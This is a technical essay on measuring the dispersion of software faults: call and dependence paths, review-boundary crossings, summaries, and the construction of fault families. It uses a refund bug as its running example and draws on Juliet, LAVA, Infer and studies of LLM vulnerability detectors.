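Even a complete record of calls does not show how the refund fault works, because the number travels from `parse_amount` to `order_total` inside a stored record. The richest graph that Musco and colleagues built has a node for each shared field. A similar node for `orders` would create a second route, five edges long, through `run_import`, `save_order`, `orders` and `load_order`. Some tools draw one edge from the function that writes a field to the function that reads it, which would shorten the route to four edges. Musco and colleagues treat the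 two kinds of graph as equivalent for predicting failures, but the graphs give different distances.

A *program dependence graph* follows the data more closely. It has a node for each statement or condition and an arrow for each data or control dependence. To cover a whole program, a tool joins the graphs of its functions by linking arguments to parameters and returned values to the calls that receive them. *Slicing* follows these arrows from a chosen statement, either forward to find everything it can affect (the forward slice) or backward to find everything that can affect it (the backward slice). To find the dependency paths of a seeded fault, an experimenter finds the statements in both the forward slice from the trigger and the backward slice from the effect.

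Part 2 of the refund fault is a deletion, so the faulty program contains no statement to start a slice from. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities*, with security fixes that only add lines. They sliced the fixed program, which contains those lines, then removed from the slice every statement that the vulnerable program lacks. An experimenter can slice the correct version of the shop in the same way.

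The refund fault's dependency path runs from `parse_amount` through `save_order`, `load_order` and `order_total` to `issue_refund`. The trigger is four steps from the effect, and the fault's two parts are three steps apart. This count leaves out `run_import`, which only passes the result of `parse_amount` to `save_order`. Including it would make five steps from trigger to effect. Either convention works if the experimenter applies it to every version of the fault. `log` does not create a shortcut because nothing it does affects the value in `order_total`.

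The step from `save_order` to `load_order` is the hardest for tools to find. In the listing, `orders` is a Python dictionary, and a tool that tracks global variables can connect the write to the read. A real shop would use a database, so the link would exist only in the table and column names inside query text, which most tools don't follow.

Tools can lose track of data even inside a program. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, on 50 known memory leaks. CodeQL missed 22 of them, even after the researchers listed each project's own functions for allocating and releasing memory. Its built-in queries focus on objects held in local variables and often miss a leak once the program has stored the object in a field or global variable. An experimenter who knows where a seeded fault's data go can add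 a missing edge by hand, but should report doing so.

### Shortest and executed paths

Two functions often have several paths between them, and a fault may never take the shortest one. Naeimian found such parallel paths in the call graphs of three open-source Java projects. Suppose that `issue_refund` also called `parse_amount` directly, but only for amounts that start with "USD". A static tool would then report a one-step path from `parse_amount` to `issue_refund`. The refund fault occurs only when the amount has no currency code, so it would still take the four-step path through the stored record.

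An experimenter can find the executed path by running the program on an input that triggers the fault. This method covers only the inputs someone tried, but that matters less here because the experimenter has a triggering input from the start. The experimenter has to tag the value and record each statement that handles it, a technique called *taint tracking*. A record of calls is not enough because the import finishes before the refunds begin.

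Knowing that a path connects two functions is of little use in a large program. Yang, Harman and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Dependence Clusters for Effort-Aware Fault-Proneness Prediction*, looked for groups of functions that all depend on one another, directly or through other functions. In five open-source systems, these groups contained between 11.6 and 46.2 percent of all functions. The largest, in the GCC compiler, had 4,083 of the program's 13,612 functions, with a path from each to every other. They also describe earlier research in which more than half of the programs had a global variable responsible for such a group. Such a variable creates shortcuts in a dependence graph, much as `log` does in a call graph.

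The length of a path also depends on what counts as a step. The refund fault has four steps between functions but eight between statements. Its nine statements are the new test for a currency code, the `return` below it, two lines in `run_import`, the write to `orders`, the `return` in `load_order`, two lines in `order_total`, and the payout. If a programmer split the last line of `order_total` into an assignment and a `return`, the path would have nine steps, though the program would behave the same. Counting steps between functions is less sensitive to such differences in style, but counting steps between statements is more informative when a value goes through a long calculation inside one function.

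### Path lengths in real vulnerabilities

Li, Li and colleagues provide the best figures for faults that nobody planted. They collected 769 known vulnerabilities, with their fixes, from 53 open-source C and C++ products. For each vulnerability, they identified the function that the fix changed and the function in which the program first goes wrong. They call the second the "vulnerability-triggering" function, but in the terms used here it contains the effect, not the trigger.

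These were different functions in 24.3 percent of the vulnerabilities, and the paths between them had an average of 2.8 "layers". Each function on the path counts as a layer, including the ones at both ends, so 2.8 layers is 1.8 steps. The distance is zero in the other vulnerabilities, so the average for all 769 is roughly 0.4 steps.

The length depends on how the two functions are related. In 18.1 percent of the vulnerabilities, the changed function calls the one with the effect, directly or through others, and the average length is 1.6 steps. In 6.2 percent, the effect appears after the changed function has returned, and the average is 2.5 steps. Division-by-zero errors in this second group average 6.7 steps, but the group has only about 48 vulnerabilities across many error types.

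By this standard, the refund fault's four steps make a long path. But Li, Li and colleagues measure from the fix instead of from where the input enters, so their paths can be shorter than those from trigger to effect. If a programmer repaired the refund fault by restoring the conversion in `order_total`, their method would give a distance of one step.

Long paths may also be underrepresented. The researchers first ran their tool VulTrigger, which builds slices from each fix and looks for statements where the error could appear. They set it to stop after three layers, and it missed 58.2 percent of the vulnerabilities that involved two different functions. Some misses came from implicit links between variables, and others from Joern, the program that built the dependence graphs. At least two researchers then checked each vulnerability by hand, so the published averages depend heavily on how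 well people can trace long paths.

Li, Li and colleagues also tested five machine-learning detectors that judge one function at a time. They conclude that changed functions are harder to detect when the effect is in another function, because F-measures for these were 4 to 7 points lower than for vulnerabilities contained in one function. This evidence is weak because the two test sets had different shares of vulnerable functions, about 41 and 48 percent judging by the published error rates. That difference alone would produce a gap of about 7 points for a detector that flagged every function. The tested detectors came close to doing so, flagging 73 to 84 percent of the safe functions.

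### Small edits with long paths

A fault in one place can have an effect several steps away. If an experimenter changes `dollars * 100` to `dollars * 10` in `parse_amount`, every count of parts or files is 1, but the wrong payout appears four steps away. Li, Li and colleagues describe a real vulnerability (CVE-2017-13000) whose fix corrects one line in a function that prints network packets. Without the fix, that function passes a wrong memory position to a second function, which passes it to a third, which reads memory it shouldn't.

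A fault's parts can also be spread across many files while each stays close to the effect. Suppose ten functions in ten files each supply one fee for an invoice, and each wrongly drops fractions of a cent. One function calls all ten and adds up the results, so the total can be several cents too low. Each of the ten parts is only one step from that effect.

The number of edited functions is a poor guide to path length, so an experimenter who wants to vary path length has to measure it directly. Earlier studies assumed that a vulnerability crosses functions if its fix changes more than one function. When Li, Li and colleagues tested this rule, it missed 90.9 percent of the vulnerabilities that crossed functions, and only 7.8 percent of those it selected actually did.

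### Distance in tokens

Language models read code as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The number of tokens between two parts measures how much text separates them in the model's input. It depends on the order of the files and on the amount of unrelated code between the parts. Adding 20,000 tokens of unrelated code between `parse_amount` and `order_total` would increase this distance by 20,000 tokens but leave the distances along calls and data unchanged. Wrapping `load_order` in a short function would add a step to the path but very few tokens.

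Research on small code models treats the two kinds of distance separately. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, tested whether a model's internal representations reflected the distance between two tokens in the syntax tree, and whether they reflected the flow of one variable's value into another. When the tests were repeated on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, one model, CodeSSM, represented data flow best in the long inputs, but its later layers became worse at representing which tokens were neighbours in the tree. CodeSSM is much smaller than the models that review code, which may behave differently.

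The amount of text also seems to matter for larger models. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, on 265 known vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities they missed tended to be in larger files. In one example, the whole fault was within one function, which allocated memory and returned early without releasing it. The file had more than 17,000 lines, and both agents overlooked the project's own allocation function. File size made little difference to two other tools, which combine a language model with conventional program analysis. That analysis works on a compact representation of the code instead of the full source files. Large files may also contain more difficult code, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length. An experimenter should record tokens and structural steps separately, and use the same file order for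 every version of a fault.

### Choosing a measure

The table gives the value of each measure for the refund fault in the original shop, without `log`.

| Measure | Refund fault | How to compute it | Blind spots | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected call distance | 5 | Call graph and shortest-path search | Hubs, callbacks, stored data | How many calls separate two parts? |
| Directed call distance | None | Same, following the arrows | Parts that don't call each other | How deep inside one part's calls is the other? |
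| Common-caller distance | 5 | Same, from each shared caller | Central functions that call everything | How far above the parts is the code that runs both? |
| Connecting subtree | 5 | Smallest-subtree search in the call graph | Tends to grow with the number of parts | How much of the call graph joins all the parts? |
| Function steps, trigger to effect | 4 | Slicing with Joern or CodeQL, plus edges added by hand | Databases, paths that no input can take | How many functions must a reviewer connect? |
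| Statement steps, trigger to effect | 8 | Program dependence graph | Coding style | How long is the chain of reasoning? |
| Executed path | 4 function steps | Taint tracking on an input that sets off the fault | Other inputs | Which path does the fault take? |
| Token distance | Depends on file order | The model's own tokenizer | Calls and data flow | How much text separates the parts? |

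## Counting the review boundaries a fault crosses

The refund fault's dependency path has four function steps, regardless of how the shop's code is split for review. A reviewer who has every function on the path can follow all four steps. A single review boundary between `load_order` and `order_total` can hide the fault.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fault with an even shorter path, a single call between two functions in different files of libgit2, a library that implements Git. When the called function receives an empty packet, it sets a pointer to null (it points to nothing) and returns the code for success. The caller then uses the pointer without checking it. A reviewer who has only the called function's file can't tell whether the null pointer is a mistake or a deliberate signal that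 the caller checks.

A fault in OpenSSL, an encryption library, has a much longer path. Facebook's *Finding inter-procedural bugs at scale with Infer* (2017) traces it through eight functions in six files. Yet all a reviewer of the function that goes wrong needs to know about the rest of the path is that a function it calls may return null. Path length measures how much code connects the parts of a fault, which can differ greatly from how much information a reviewer lacks.

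### Crossings and jointly needed units

The number of boundary crossings depends on both the fault and the division. If a dependency path visits the functions *f*₀, *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, and *u*(*f*) is the review unit that contains *f*, then

crossings = number of steps *i* for which *u*(*f*ᵢ₋₁) ≠ *u*(*f*ᵢ)

If units overlap, a step is a crossing only when no unit contains both its ends.

With one unit per file, the refund fault has three crossings: `imports.py` to `orders.py`, `orders.py` to `billing.py`, and `billing.py` to `refunds.py`. The remaining step, from `save_order` to `load_order`, stays inside `orders.py`. If imports and orders form one unit and billing and refunds form another, only the step from `load_order` to `order_total` is a crossing. Two choices keep the example simple. Every reviewer also gets `jobs.py`, which shows how the functions are called, and the count leaves out `run_import`,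 as the four-step path does.

A related measure is the smallest set of units that a reviewer must see together to establish the fault. Here, "establish" means tracing a particular input to a wrong result without guessing about unseen code. For the refund fault, this takes four facts:

- `parse_amount` can return a number of whole dollars (`imports.py`).
- `save_order` and `load_order` leave the amount and its unit unchanged (`orders.py`).
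- `order_total` ignores the unit (`billing.py`).
- `issue_refund` sends the result to a bank that reads it as cents (`refunds.py`).

If the units don't overlap, the size of the smallest set is the number of units that contain at least one of these facts.

| Division of the shop | Crossings | Units needed together | Both edits in one unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per function | 4 | 5 | No |
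| One unit per file | 3 | 4 | No |
| One unit per directory | 2 | 3 | No |
| Imports with orders, billing with refunds | 1 | 2 | No |
| Imports with billing, orders with refunds | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Whole shop | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The number of units is usually one more than the number of crossings. When imports are grouped with billing, however, the path crosses three times between the same two units. This may still be the best of the divisions that split the shop, because one reviewer sees both a function that can return dollars and a function that treats stored amounts as cents. That reviewer can't rule out that `save_order` converts the amounts, but has a good reason to ask. An experimenter should therefore report both the number of units and the number of crossings, and note which edits share a unit.

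The size of the set also depends on the standard of proof. According to a comment in `billing.py`, `order_total` returns cents. If a reviewer may rely on that comment, they can see the wrong result in `order_total` without reading `refunds.py`. With one unit per file, the set then has three units instead of four. The experimenter should choose the standard before the reviews begin.

Even one crossing can make separate review useless. Suppose one reviewer checks imports and orders, and another checks billing and refunds. The first sees exactly the same code whether the shop contains both parts of the fault or only part 1, which is harmless alone. Likewise, the second can't tell whether the shop contains both parts or only part 2, which is also harmless alone. Without more information, each reviewer will on average flag the faulty shop exactly as often as a shop that pays correctly. To do better,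 they need summaries of each other's code, or someone has to combine their reports.

### What a summary has to carry

Suppose the reviewer of billing and refunds also gets a one-line summary of imports and orders. The summary "Stores the order amount" is accurate but doesn't help, because it would also be true of a shop that keeps every amount in cents. With "Amounts may be in dollars if marked", the reviewer can see that `order_total` ignores the mark and report the fault. The fault crosses one review boundary in both cases, so whether the reviewer can find it depends on how the summary is worded.

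The information can also go in the other direction. A reviewer of imports and orders who learned that billing "treats every stored amount as cents" could spot the conflict with part 1. Among the real context-dependent vulnerabilities that Risse and colleagues studied, 43 to 52 percent depended on external functions, and 40 to 47 percent on the function's arguments. Summaries should therefore describe what called functions can return and what arguments callers can pass.

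With smaller units, the needed fact may have to pass through several summaries. Someone who sees only `orders.py` can write that it stores an amount and a unit, but cannot know that the unit may be dollars. That fact has to come from a summary of `imports.py`. If the summaries of `imports.py` and `orders.py` each have an independent 80 percent chance of including the needed detail, the reviewer of `billing.py` gets both details only 64 percent of the time.

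Reviewers can also state what they need to know. For each finding, the tool in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* explains the cause of the fault and the surrounding conditions under which the function would be faulty, instead of giving a single yes-or-no verdict. In the shop, such a finding might be "refunds are wrong if any record is in whole dollars". Someone with access to `imports.py` could then check whether that ever happens. With this approach, whoever writes a summary doesn't have to guess which details matter elsewhere, but the reviewer has to question an assumption that looks reasonable.

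### Summaries in static analysis

Infer, Facebook's static analyser, has used summaries to find faults across functions for years. Its summary of a function consists of preconditions, which must hold when the function starts, and postconditions, which hold when it ends. Facebook gives an example from the Android app of DuckDuckGo, a search engine:

1. The function `selectFeedById` looks up an item in a database. Its summary records that the result is either null or a valid object.
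2. Another function reads the item's web address. Its summary has the precondition that the item is a valid object.
3. A third function passes the result of the lookup to the function that reads the address. Infer considers both possible results, finds that null violates the precondition, and reports an error.

Infer can check the third function without reading the other two again. It found the OpenSSL fault the same way, with a 61-step trace, because its summary of the called function includes null as a possible result. Facebook also ran the Clang Static Analyzer, which did not find the fault. As far as Facebook's engineers knew, that tool could not follow a fault from one file to another. The fault may not have been real, since after several hours the engineers still didn't know whether the null result could occur in practice, but an OpenSSL developer added a check for it.

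Many of the bugs that Infer finds cross function boundaries. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that more than half of the fixes examined for null dereferences, data races and security issues involved several functions. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis et al., 2018) reports a share of 65 percent for data races, in which two threads use the same data at the same time and at least one changes it. These shares cover only bugs that Infer detected, and Infer will find more bugs that cross functions because it is designed to follow them. But Facebook's classification counts a race between two functions as local if each function accesses the data directly. A reader would still need both functions to notice the race, so the shares may understate how often reviewers need to combine information.

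RacerD, Infer's data race detector, is a closer precedent for the refund fault because it can link functions that never call each other. Its summaries list each access to a field, whether the code holds a lock during the access, and whether it runs on the program's main thread. RacerD then compares the summaries to find conflicts. In one example, one method changes a counter off the main thread while holding a lock, and another reads the counter on the main thread without a lock. Each method has some protection, but they can still run at the same time. Comparable summaries for the shop would record that `save_order` may write an amount in dollars and that `order_total` reads every amount as cents.

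These tools work because their designers decide in advance which facts matter. Distefano and colleagues explain that a summary keeps only the properties relevant to one analysis. For a security check, it may record that a function returns user-controlled text, but not the text itself. RacerD's summaries contain nothing about currency. A summary of `parse_amount` that recorded only whether its results could be null would be the same for the correct and faulty versions. A language model can include any kind of fact in a prose summary, but it has to choose which to include without knowing what another reviewer will need.

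### Summaries of faulty code

A summary written from faulty code may also present the fault as intended behaviour. *FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a C compiler that Anthropic built with Claude Code. A function meant to recognise C keywords immediately rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 permitted characters, which wrongly excludes `nullptr`. When Claude Code wrote a specification from the function's own code, it included this rule, so the function appeared correct. A specification based on what the callers expected did not include the rule, and comparing it with the code exposed the bug.

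FM-Agent, the team's tool, derives each function's specification from its callers' expectations, its code and knowledge of the subject, such as the C standard. It checks each function separately against its specification and runs test cases to confirm suspected bugs. It found 522 previously unknown bugs in systems of up to 143,000 lines that developers had already tested and reviewed. This is good evidence that separate review with suitable summaries can find many bugs. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many bugs the systems contained.

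For the refund fault, the calling code would supply only part of the information a specification needs. `issue_refund` treats the result of `order_total` as cents, so a specification could require `order_total` to return cents. But `issue_refund` passes only an order number, which doesn't show that a stored record may be in dollars, so someone would also have to specify what the records can contain.

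The instructions for writing a summary matter too. *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) compared several styles of summary for fixing bugs. The most helpful summaries came from models that had been told the code might contain errors. With these summaries, models fixed an average of 57.4 percent of the bugs in HumanEvalPack, a set of short programming tasks, 5 percentage points more than without a summary. These tasks don't test whether a summary preserves a fact needed in another file. In a dispersion experiment, the experimenter should save every summary and check whether it contains the needed fact, in order to tell whether a fault was missed because of the summary or because of the reviewer who received it.

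### Reviewing one commit at a time

Commits divide a codebase by time instead of by location. Majumdar (2026), in *CrossCommitVuln-Bench*, studied 15 known vulnerabilities in Python projects that each arose from several commits. Each vulnerability had an average of 3.1 contributing commits, and the median time between the first and last was 58 days. Two static analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, flagged 2 of the 15 vulnerabilities when run on the individual commits and 4 when run on the full code just before the fix.

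The full scan found the same two vulnerabilities as the commit scans, plus two more. This difference could easily be due to chance, because if the two methods were equally good, two disagreements would favour the same method half the time. The two shared detections were also poor. One was a warning about `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, in commits whose titles described them as security improvements. Majumdar argues that developers would dismiss such a warning. The other concerned a secret key written into the code and missed the main problem, that more than 200 entry points to the program had no access control.

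The selection of vulnerabilities also favoured a low detection rate for single commits. Majumdar kept a vulnerability only if every contributing commit looked like a legitimate change, and excluded two candidates because the danger was evident in a commit. The result therefore doesn't show how often commit-by-commit review misses vulnerabilities in general. The division into commits also can't explain why both tools missed 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities even when given the full code. Some projects wrapped dangerous operations in their own functions, which the tools' rules didn't cover. Others lacked a necessary check, but the rules were designed to detect the presence of dangerous code.

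It is also unclear how much code the commit-by-commit scans covered. Majumdar describes checking out each contributing commit, which restores the whole codebase as it was at that time, and running both tools. If the tools scanned everything, the scan of the last contributing commit should already have included all the code behind the vulnerability. The two methods would then differ in the date of the code scanned, not the amount. Majumdar may have counted only warnings about the commit's own changes, but doesn't mention such a filter when describing the experiment.

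Once all the commits are in place, the current version contains the connected code, so Majumdar seems wrong to argue that even a perfect analyser of the whole codebase would need information from earlier commits to follow these vulnerabilities. A test of commit-by-commit review should specify whether the reviewer gets only the changes or the full code as of each commit, because a deletion such as part 2 of the refund fault is visible only in the changes.

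### Adding callers and called functions

Another way to vary what a reviewer sees is to add the code on the other side of a function call, which can help in some cases. *VULPO* (2025) describes a Linux vulnerability in which a function does not check whether `devm_kasprintf` returned null. The small model Qwen3-4B consistently classified the function as safe when given only that function's code. It identified the problem when also given the code of `devm_kasprintf` and of the function that `devm_kasprintf` calls, where the null result can arise. Because the needed fact was two calls away, adding only `devm_kasprintf` might not have been enough.

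Lira and colleagues ran a larger test of the effect of added code, using vulnerabilities from open-source projects in C, C++ and Python. Each model judged a function alone, with the functions it directly calls, or with its direct callers. Each comparison in the table uses one set of 140 to 237 functions, judged with and without the extra code.

| Model | Called functions added | Callers added |
|---|---|---|
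| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8% → 54.0% | 70.6% → 69.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6% → 84.2% | 87.8% → 77.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% → 97.9% | 96.8% → 97.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 95.5% | 99.3% → 96.4% |

Of these changes, only the drops for GPT-4.1 Mini with called functions and for GPT-5 Mini with callers were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Lira and colleagues conclude that more context does not consistently improve detection. The extra code roughly doubled the prompts' length for C functions, so either the amount of text or its content could have caused the drops.

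A bigger problem is that every function in the test was vulnerable. A reviewer who always answered "vulnerable" would score 100 percent, so Claude Haiku's scores near 98 percent don't show that it can tell vulnerable code from safe code. GPT-4.1 Mini's drop is equally hard to interpret. The called functions may have distracted it from real vulnerabilities, or made it less likely to flag any function, vulnerable or safe. If it also raised fewer false alarms, its overall judgement could have improved.

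*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* shows how misleading such a test can be. It tested two small code models on a mixture of vulnerable and safe functions, with and without their callers, called functions and global variables. On one dataset, the extra code raised the share of vulnerable functions that CodeBERT flagged from 63.0 to 72.9 percent, but slightly lowered its overall accuracy, from 53.2 to 52.5 percent. UniXcoder's share fell from 69.5 to 56.2 percent, while its accuracy fell only from 56.7 to 54.2 percent. A test with only vulnerable functions would have shown a large improvement for CodeBERT and a large decline for UniXcoder, although both results came mainly from a change in how readily the models flagged code.

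Lira and colleagues also checked the models' explanations for a sample of functions shown alone. For Claude Haiku, 243 of 251 explanations identified the correct type of vulnerability, its location and its cause. This is evidence against indiscriminate guessing, although one person scored the explanations and the models may have seen these public vulnerabilities in training. But a correct explanation of how a function could fail doesn't show that it does fail. If a programmer fixed the libgit2 fault by adding a check to the caller, the called function wouldn't change. A reviewer who saw only that function could give the same explanation before and after the fix, but after the fix it would be a false alarm.

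## Building versions of one fault that differ in dispersion

A fault family keeps the fault the same and changes only where it lies. To build one, an experimenter:

1. chooses a fault and writes a test that fails because of it;
2. picks one measure of dispersion and fixes its levels in advance;
3. makes a correct version, a faulty version and a clean twin for each level;
4. runs the test on all of them, measures the distances again, and discards any version that fails a check.

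For the refund fault, the test can be:

```python
def test_refund_without_currency_code():
    main([("A1", "40")], ["A1"])
    assert payouts == [("A1", 4000)]
```

The correct shop passes. The faulty shop fails because it records a payout of 40 cents instead of 4,000. The test uses only `main` and `payouts`, so the experimenter can rearrange the code between them. A test that gave `order_total` an invented record in dollars would be unsuitable, because it would fail with part 2 alone. A second test, with the amount "USD 40", should pass in every version, which confirms that the fault still affects only amounts without a currency code. Each test needs a fresh process, because `orders` and `payouts` keep their contents between calls. The experimenter keeps both tests out of the copies that reviewers read.

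### Five levels of the refund fault

The refund fault's dependency path has five functions, which an experimenter can spread over one to five files without changing what they do. In the table, a vertical bar separates files. All files are directly in `shop`, each file is one review unit, and every reviewer also gets `jobs.py`.

| Level | Arrangement of the functions | Files with edits | Function steps | Crossings |
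|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five together | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | `parse_amount`, `save_order`, `load_order` \| `order_total`, `issue_refund` | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | `parse_amount` \| `save_order`, `load_order` \| `order_total`, `issue_refund` | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | `parse_amount` \| `save_order`, `load_order` \| `order_total` \| `issue_refund` | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | one function per file | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Level 4 has the same grouping as the original listing. The four edited lines are identical at every level, the call distance between the parts stays at 5, and the directory distance stays at 0. The number of crossings rises by one with each level. An experimenter who recorded only the number of edited files would see no difference between levels 2 and 5. The files get shorter as the functions separate, so the experimenter has to add unrelated functions to keep the review units the same size.

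Path length needs a second family. The simplest way to lengthen a path is to add a *relay*, a function that only passes a value on:

```python
def fetch_order(order_id):
    return load_order(order_id)
```

If `order_total` calls `fetch_order` instead of `load_order`, the stored amount takes one more step. The four-step count leaves out `run_import` because it only passes a value on, so it would leave out every relay too. Versions with relays therefore need a count that includes such functions, which gives the original path five steps. Adding one to four relays lengthens the path to between six and nine steps, and adds no crossings if the relays are all in the same file as `load_order`. Combining the five arrangements with zero to four relays gives 25 versions, in which path length and crossings vary independently.

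The number of parts is harder to vary. Suppose that the correct `load_order` also converted dollar records to cents and relabelled them. The shop would then have two safeguards, and the fault would need three parts: the new lines in `parse_amount` and a deletion in each of the other two functions. Undoing any one of them would restore correct refunds. But building faults this way requires a different correct program for each number of parts, and faults with more parts also have more edited lines.

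### Ways to vary the spread

Experimenters can vary dispersion in several ways, including moving functions and adding relays, and these methods affect different measures. In the crossings column, each file is one review unit, except where the experimenter moves the boundaries.

| Method | Parts | Files on the path | Path length | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template that passes a value through more functions in more files | Same | Rises | Rises | Rises |
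| Refactoring within a file | Same | Same | Rises | Same |
| Moving functions between files | Same | Rises | Same | Rises |
| Moving the review boundaries | Same | Same | Same | Rises |
| Selecting natural faults | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing its behaviour. For example, moving the line that adds a payout out of `issue_refund` and into a new function, `record_payout`, makes the path from trigger to effect one step longer, again counting functions that only pass a value on. It doesn't change the distance between the fault's two parts along that path, because the new step comes after both. `fetch_order` lengthens both distances. Neither function changes the call distance between the parts, so the experimenter has to state which distance the family is meant to vary.

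Moving the review boundaries is the cleanest way to measure the decomposition gap. The code stays the same, so whole-codebase detection has to be measured only once, and no added function can draw attention to the fault. But smaller units also contain less code, which may make them easier to read. This method also can't show whether a longer path is harder to follow for a reviewer who can see the whole codebase.

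Natural faults are the most realistic, but they differ in more than spread, so selecting them does not produce versions of one fault. They are more useful after the experiments, for checking whether a pattern found with seeded faults also appears in natural ones.

### The Juliet test suite

The main precedent for fault families is Juliet, a collection of small programs that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built to test static analysers. Version 1.2 has 61,387 test cases in C and C++, according to NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++ User Guide* (2012). They cover 118 entries of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

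Each test case targets one flaw and has a two-digit *flow variant*, which specifies how control or data reaches the flaw. Variant 01 is the simplest form. Variants 02 to 22 change the control flow, for instance by putting the flaw inside a condition that is always true. Variants from 31 upwards change the data flow. The table lists the variants most relevant to dispersion, with each file treated as a review unit.

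| Variant | How the data travel | Function steps | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Within one function | 0 | 0 |
| 41 | As an argument to a second function in the same file | 1 | 0 |
| 45 | Through a global variable in the same file | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | As an argument, through two functions in two files | 1 | 1 |
| 52 | As an argument, through three functions in three files | 2 | 2 |
| 53 | As an argument, through four functions in four files | 3 | 3 |
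| 54 | As an argument, through five functions in five files | 4 | 4 |
| 61 | As a result returned from a function in another file | 1 | 1 |
| 68 | Through a global variable, between two files | 1 | 1 |

*Juliet C/C++ 1.2 with extra support*, a test suite distributed by the US standards institute NIST, includes versions of one flaw that differ in how many functions they span. In each version, the program reads the name of a code library from a file and loads whatever library is named there. In variant 51, one function reads the name and passes it to a second function, which loads the library. In variants 52 to 54, the name passes through one, two or three more functions on the way. The *source*, where the data enter, and the *sink*, where the program uses them, do the same thing in every variant.

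This consistency was possible because most of the cases came from a program that NSA calls the Test Case Template Engine. A developer wrote a flaw once, and the engine generated the variants. It couldn't handle some types of flaw, so developers wrote those cases by hand, and only in the simplest form.

Juliet's variants 51 to 54 form a four-level fault family in which path length and the number of files rise together. If a reviewer found the flaw in variant 51 but missed it in 54, either the longer path or the extra files could be responsible. Comparing variants 41 and 51 isolates the effect of the file boundary for the shortest path, since both have two functions and only the file boundary differs. The same comparison at longer distances would require single-file versions of 52, 53 and 54, which Juliet doesn't have.

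In these four variants, each function also calls the next, so a reader can trace the flaw by following the calls. The refund fault is more like variant 68, where one function stores data in a global variable and another reads it. Juliet has no versions of variant 68 with a longer chain of functions.

Almost every test case also contains corrected code that does a similar job. In the data flow variants, this code comes in up to two forms. Functions with "G2B" in their names send safe data from a good source to the flawed sink, and those with "B2G" send unsafe data from the bad source to a repaired sink. The refund fault has the same structure. Part 1 creates a bad source, part 2 creates a bad sink, and repairing either one fixes the fault. NSA's developers couldn't write a proper correction for a few types of flaw, and they advise excluding these cases when counting false alarms. None of these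 cases has data flow variants, so this doesn't affect variants 51 to 54.

NSA considered planting flaws in real programs but decided that the studies would be too complex and would cover fewer kinds of code. Even the complicated test cases it wrote instead are much simpler than ordinary software, and NSA warns that tools may find flaws in these cases that they would rarely find in other code. The lack of surrounding code is a particular problem for an experiment on dispersion. Variant 54 consists of five short files in which almost everything concerns the flaw or its correction, so a reviewer does not first have to work out which five files belong together, as they would in a real codebase.

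### Changing one attribute at a time

*A Taxonomy of Buffer Overflows for Evaluating Static and Dynamic Software Testing* describes an earlier collection with a stricter rule for making variants. Kratkiewicz and Lippmann started from a C program that writes one character just past the end of a ten-character array, and changed its attributes one at a time. They described such overflows by 22 attributes, including the type of data, the kind of loop and the size of the overflow, so covering every combination was impractical.

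The result was 291 test cases, each with one version that has no overflow and three that overflow by 1, 8 and 4,096 bytes. A 22-digit code at the top of each file records the value of every attribute. An experimenter could label each version in a fault family with a similar code, using one digit each for parts, files, path length and crossings. Comparing two codes would then show whether the versions differ in more than one respect.

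Two of the attributes concern dispersion. *Scope* records whether the program creates the array and overflows it in the same function, in two functions of one file, or in two files, with separate values for global arrays. *Alias of buffer address* counts how many times the program passes the array's address on, up to twice. These attributes can't always vary separately. If the overflow moves to another function, the program usually has to pass the address there, so the alias count rises too. Kratkiewicz and Lippmann acknowledge this and instruct users to set both values. The experimenter should therefore report which measures had to change together.

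The corpus also has no case in which one file defines a global array and another overflows it. Such a case would be the closest match to the refund fault, where functions in different files communicate through `orders`.

### Planting faults automatically

Both collections consist of small artificial programs. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, in *LAVA*, instead planted memory errors in real C programs, without manual work on each error. They mention an earlier project that took about six months to assemble fourteen well-documented historical bugs. LAVA can add one to `file`, a program of 13,000 lines, in about 15 seconds. It works in four steps:

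1. It runs the program on an input and uses taint tracking to find input bytes that the program copies but hardly uses.
2. It looks for a later point in the run where such a value could cause a memory error.
3. It adds code that makes the value available there and causes the error if the value equals a chosen number.
4. It compiles the program and runs it on an input containing that number, to confirm the error.

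The first two steps produce many pairs of places, so an experimenter could vary the distance between the two places by choosing different pairs. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues wanted bugs throughout a program's run, not versions of one bug at several distances, but the method could supply candidates for both.

How LAVA connects the two places affects which distance varies. If the value isn't available at the second place, LAVA stores it in a static or global variable and reads it back there. Two functions may then be twenty calls apart but only one data step apart. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes a later "dataflow mode", in which the program passes the values from function to function. The dependency path should then get longer with each intervening call, so this mode is better for a family based on path length.

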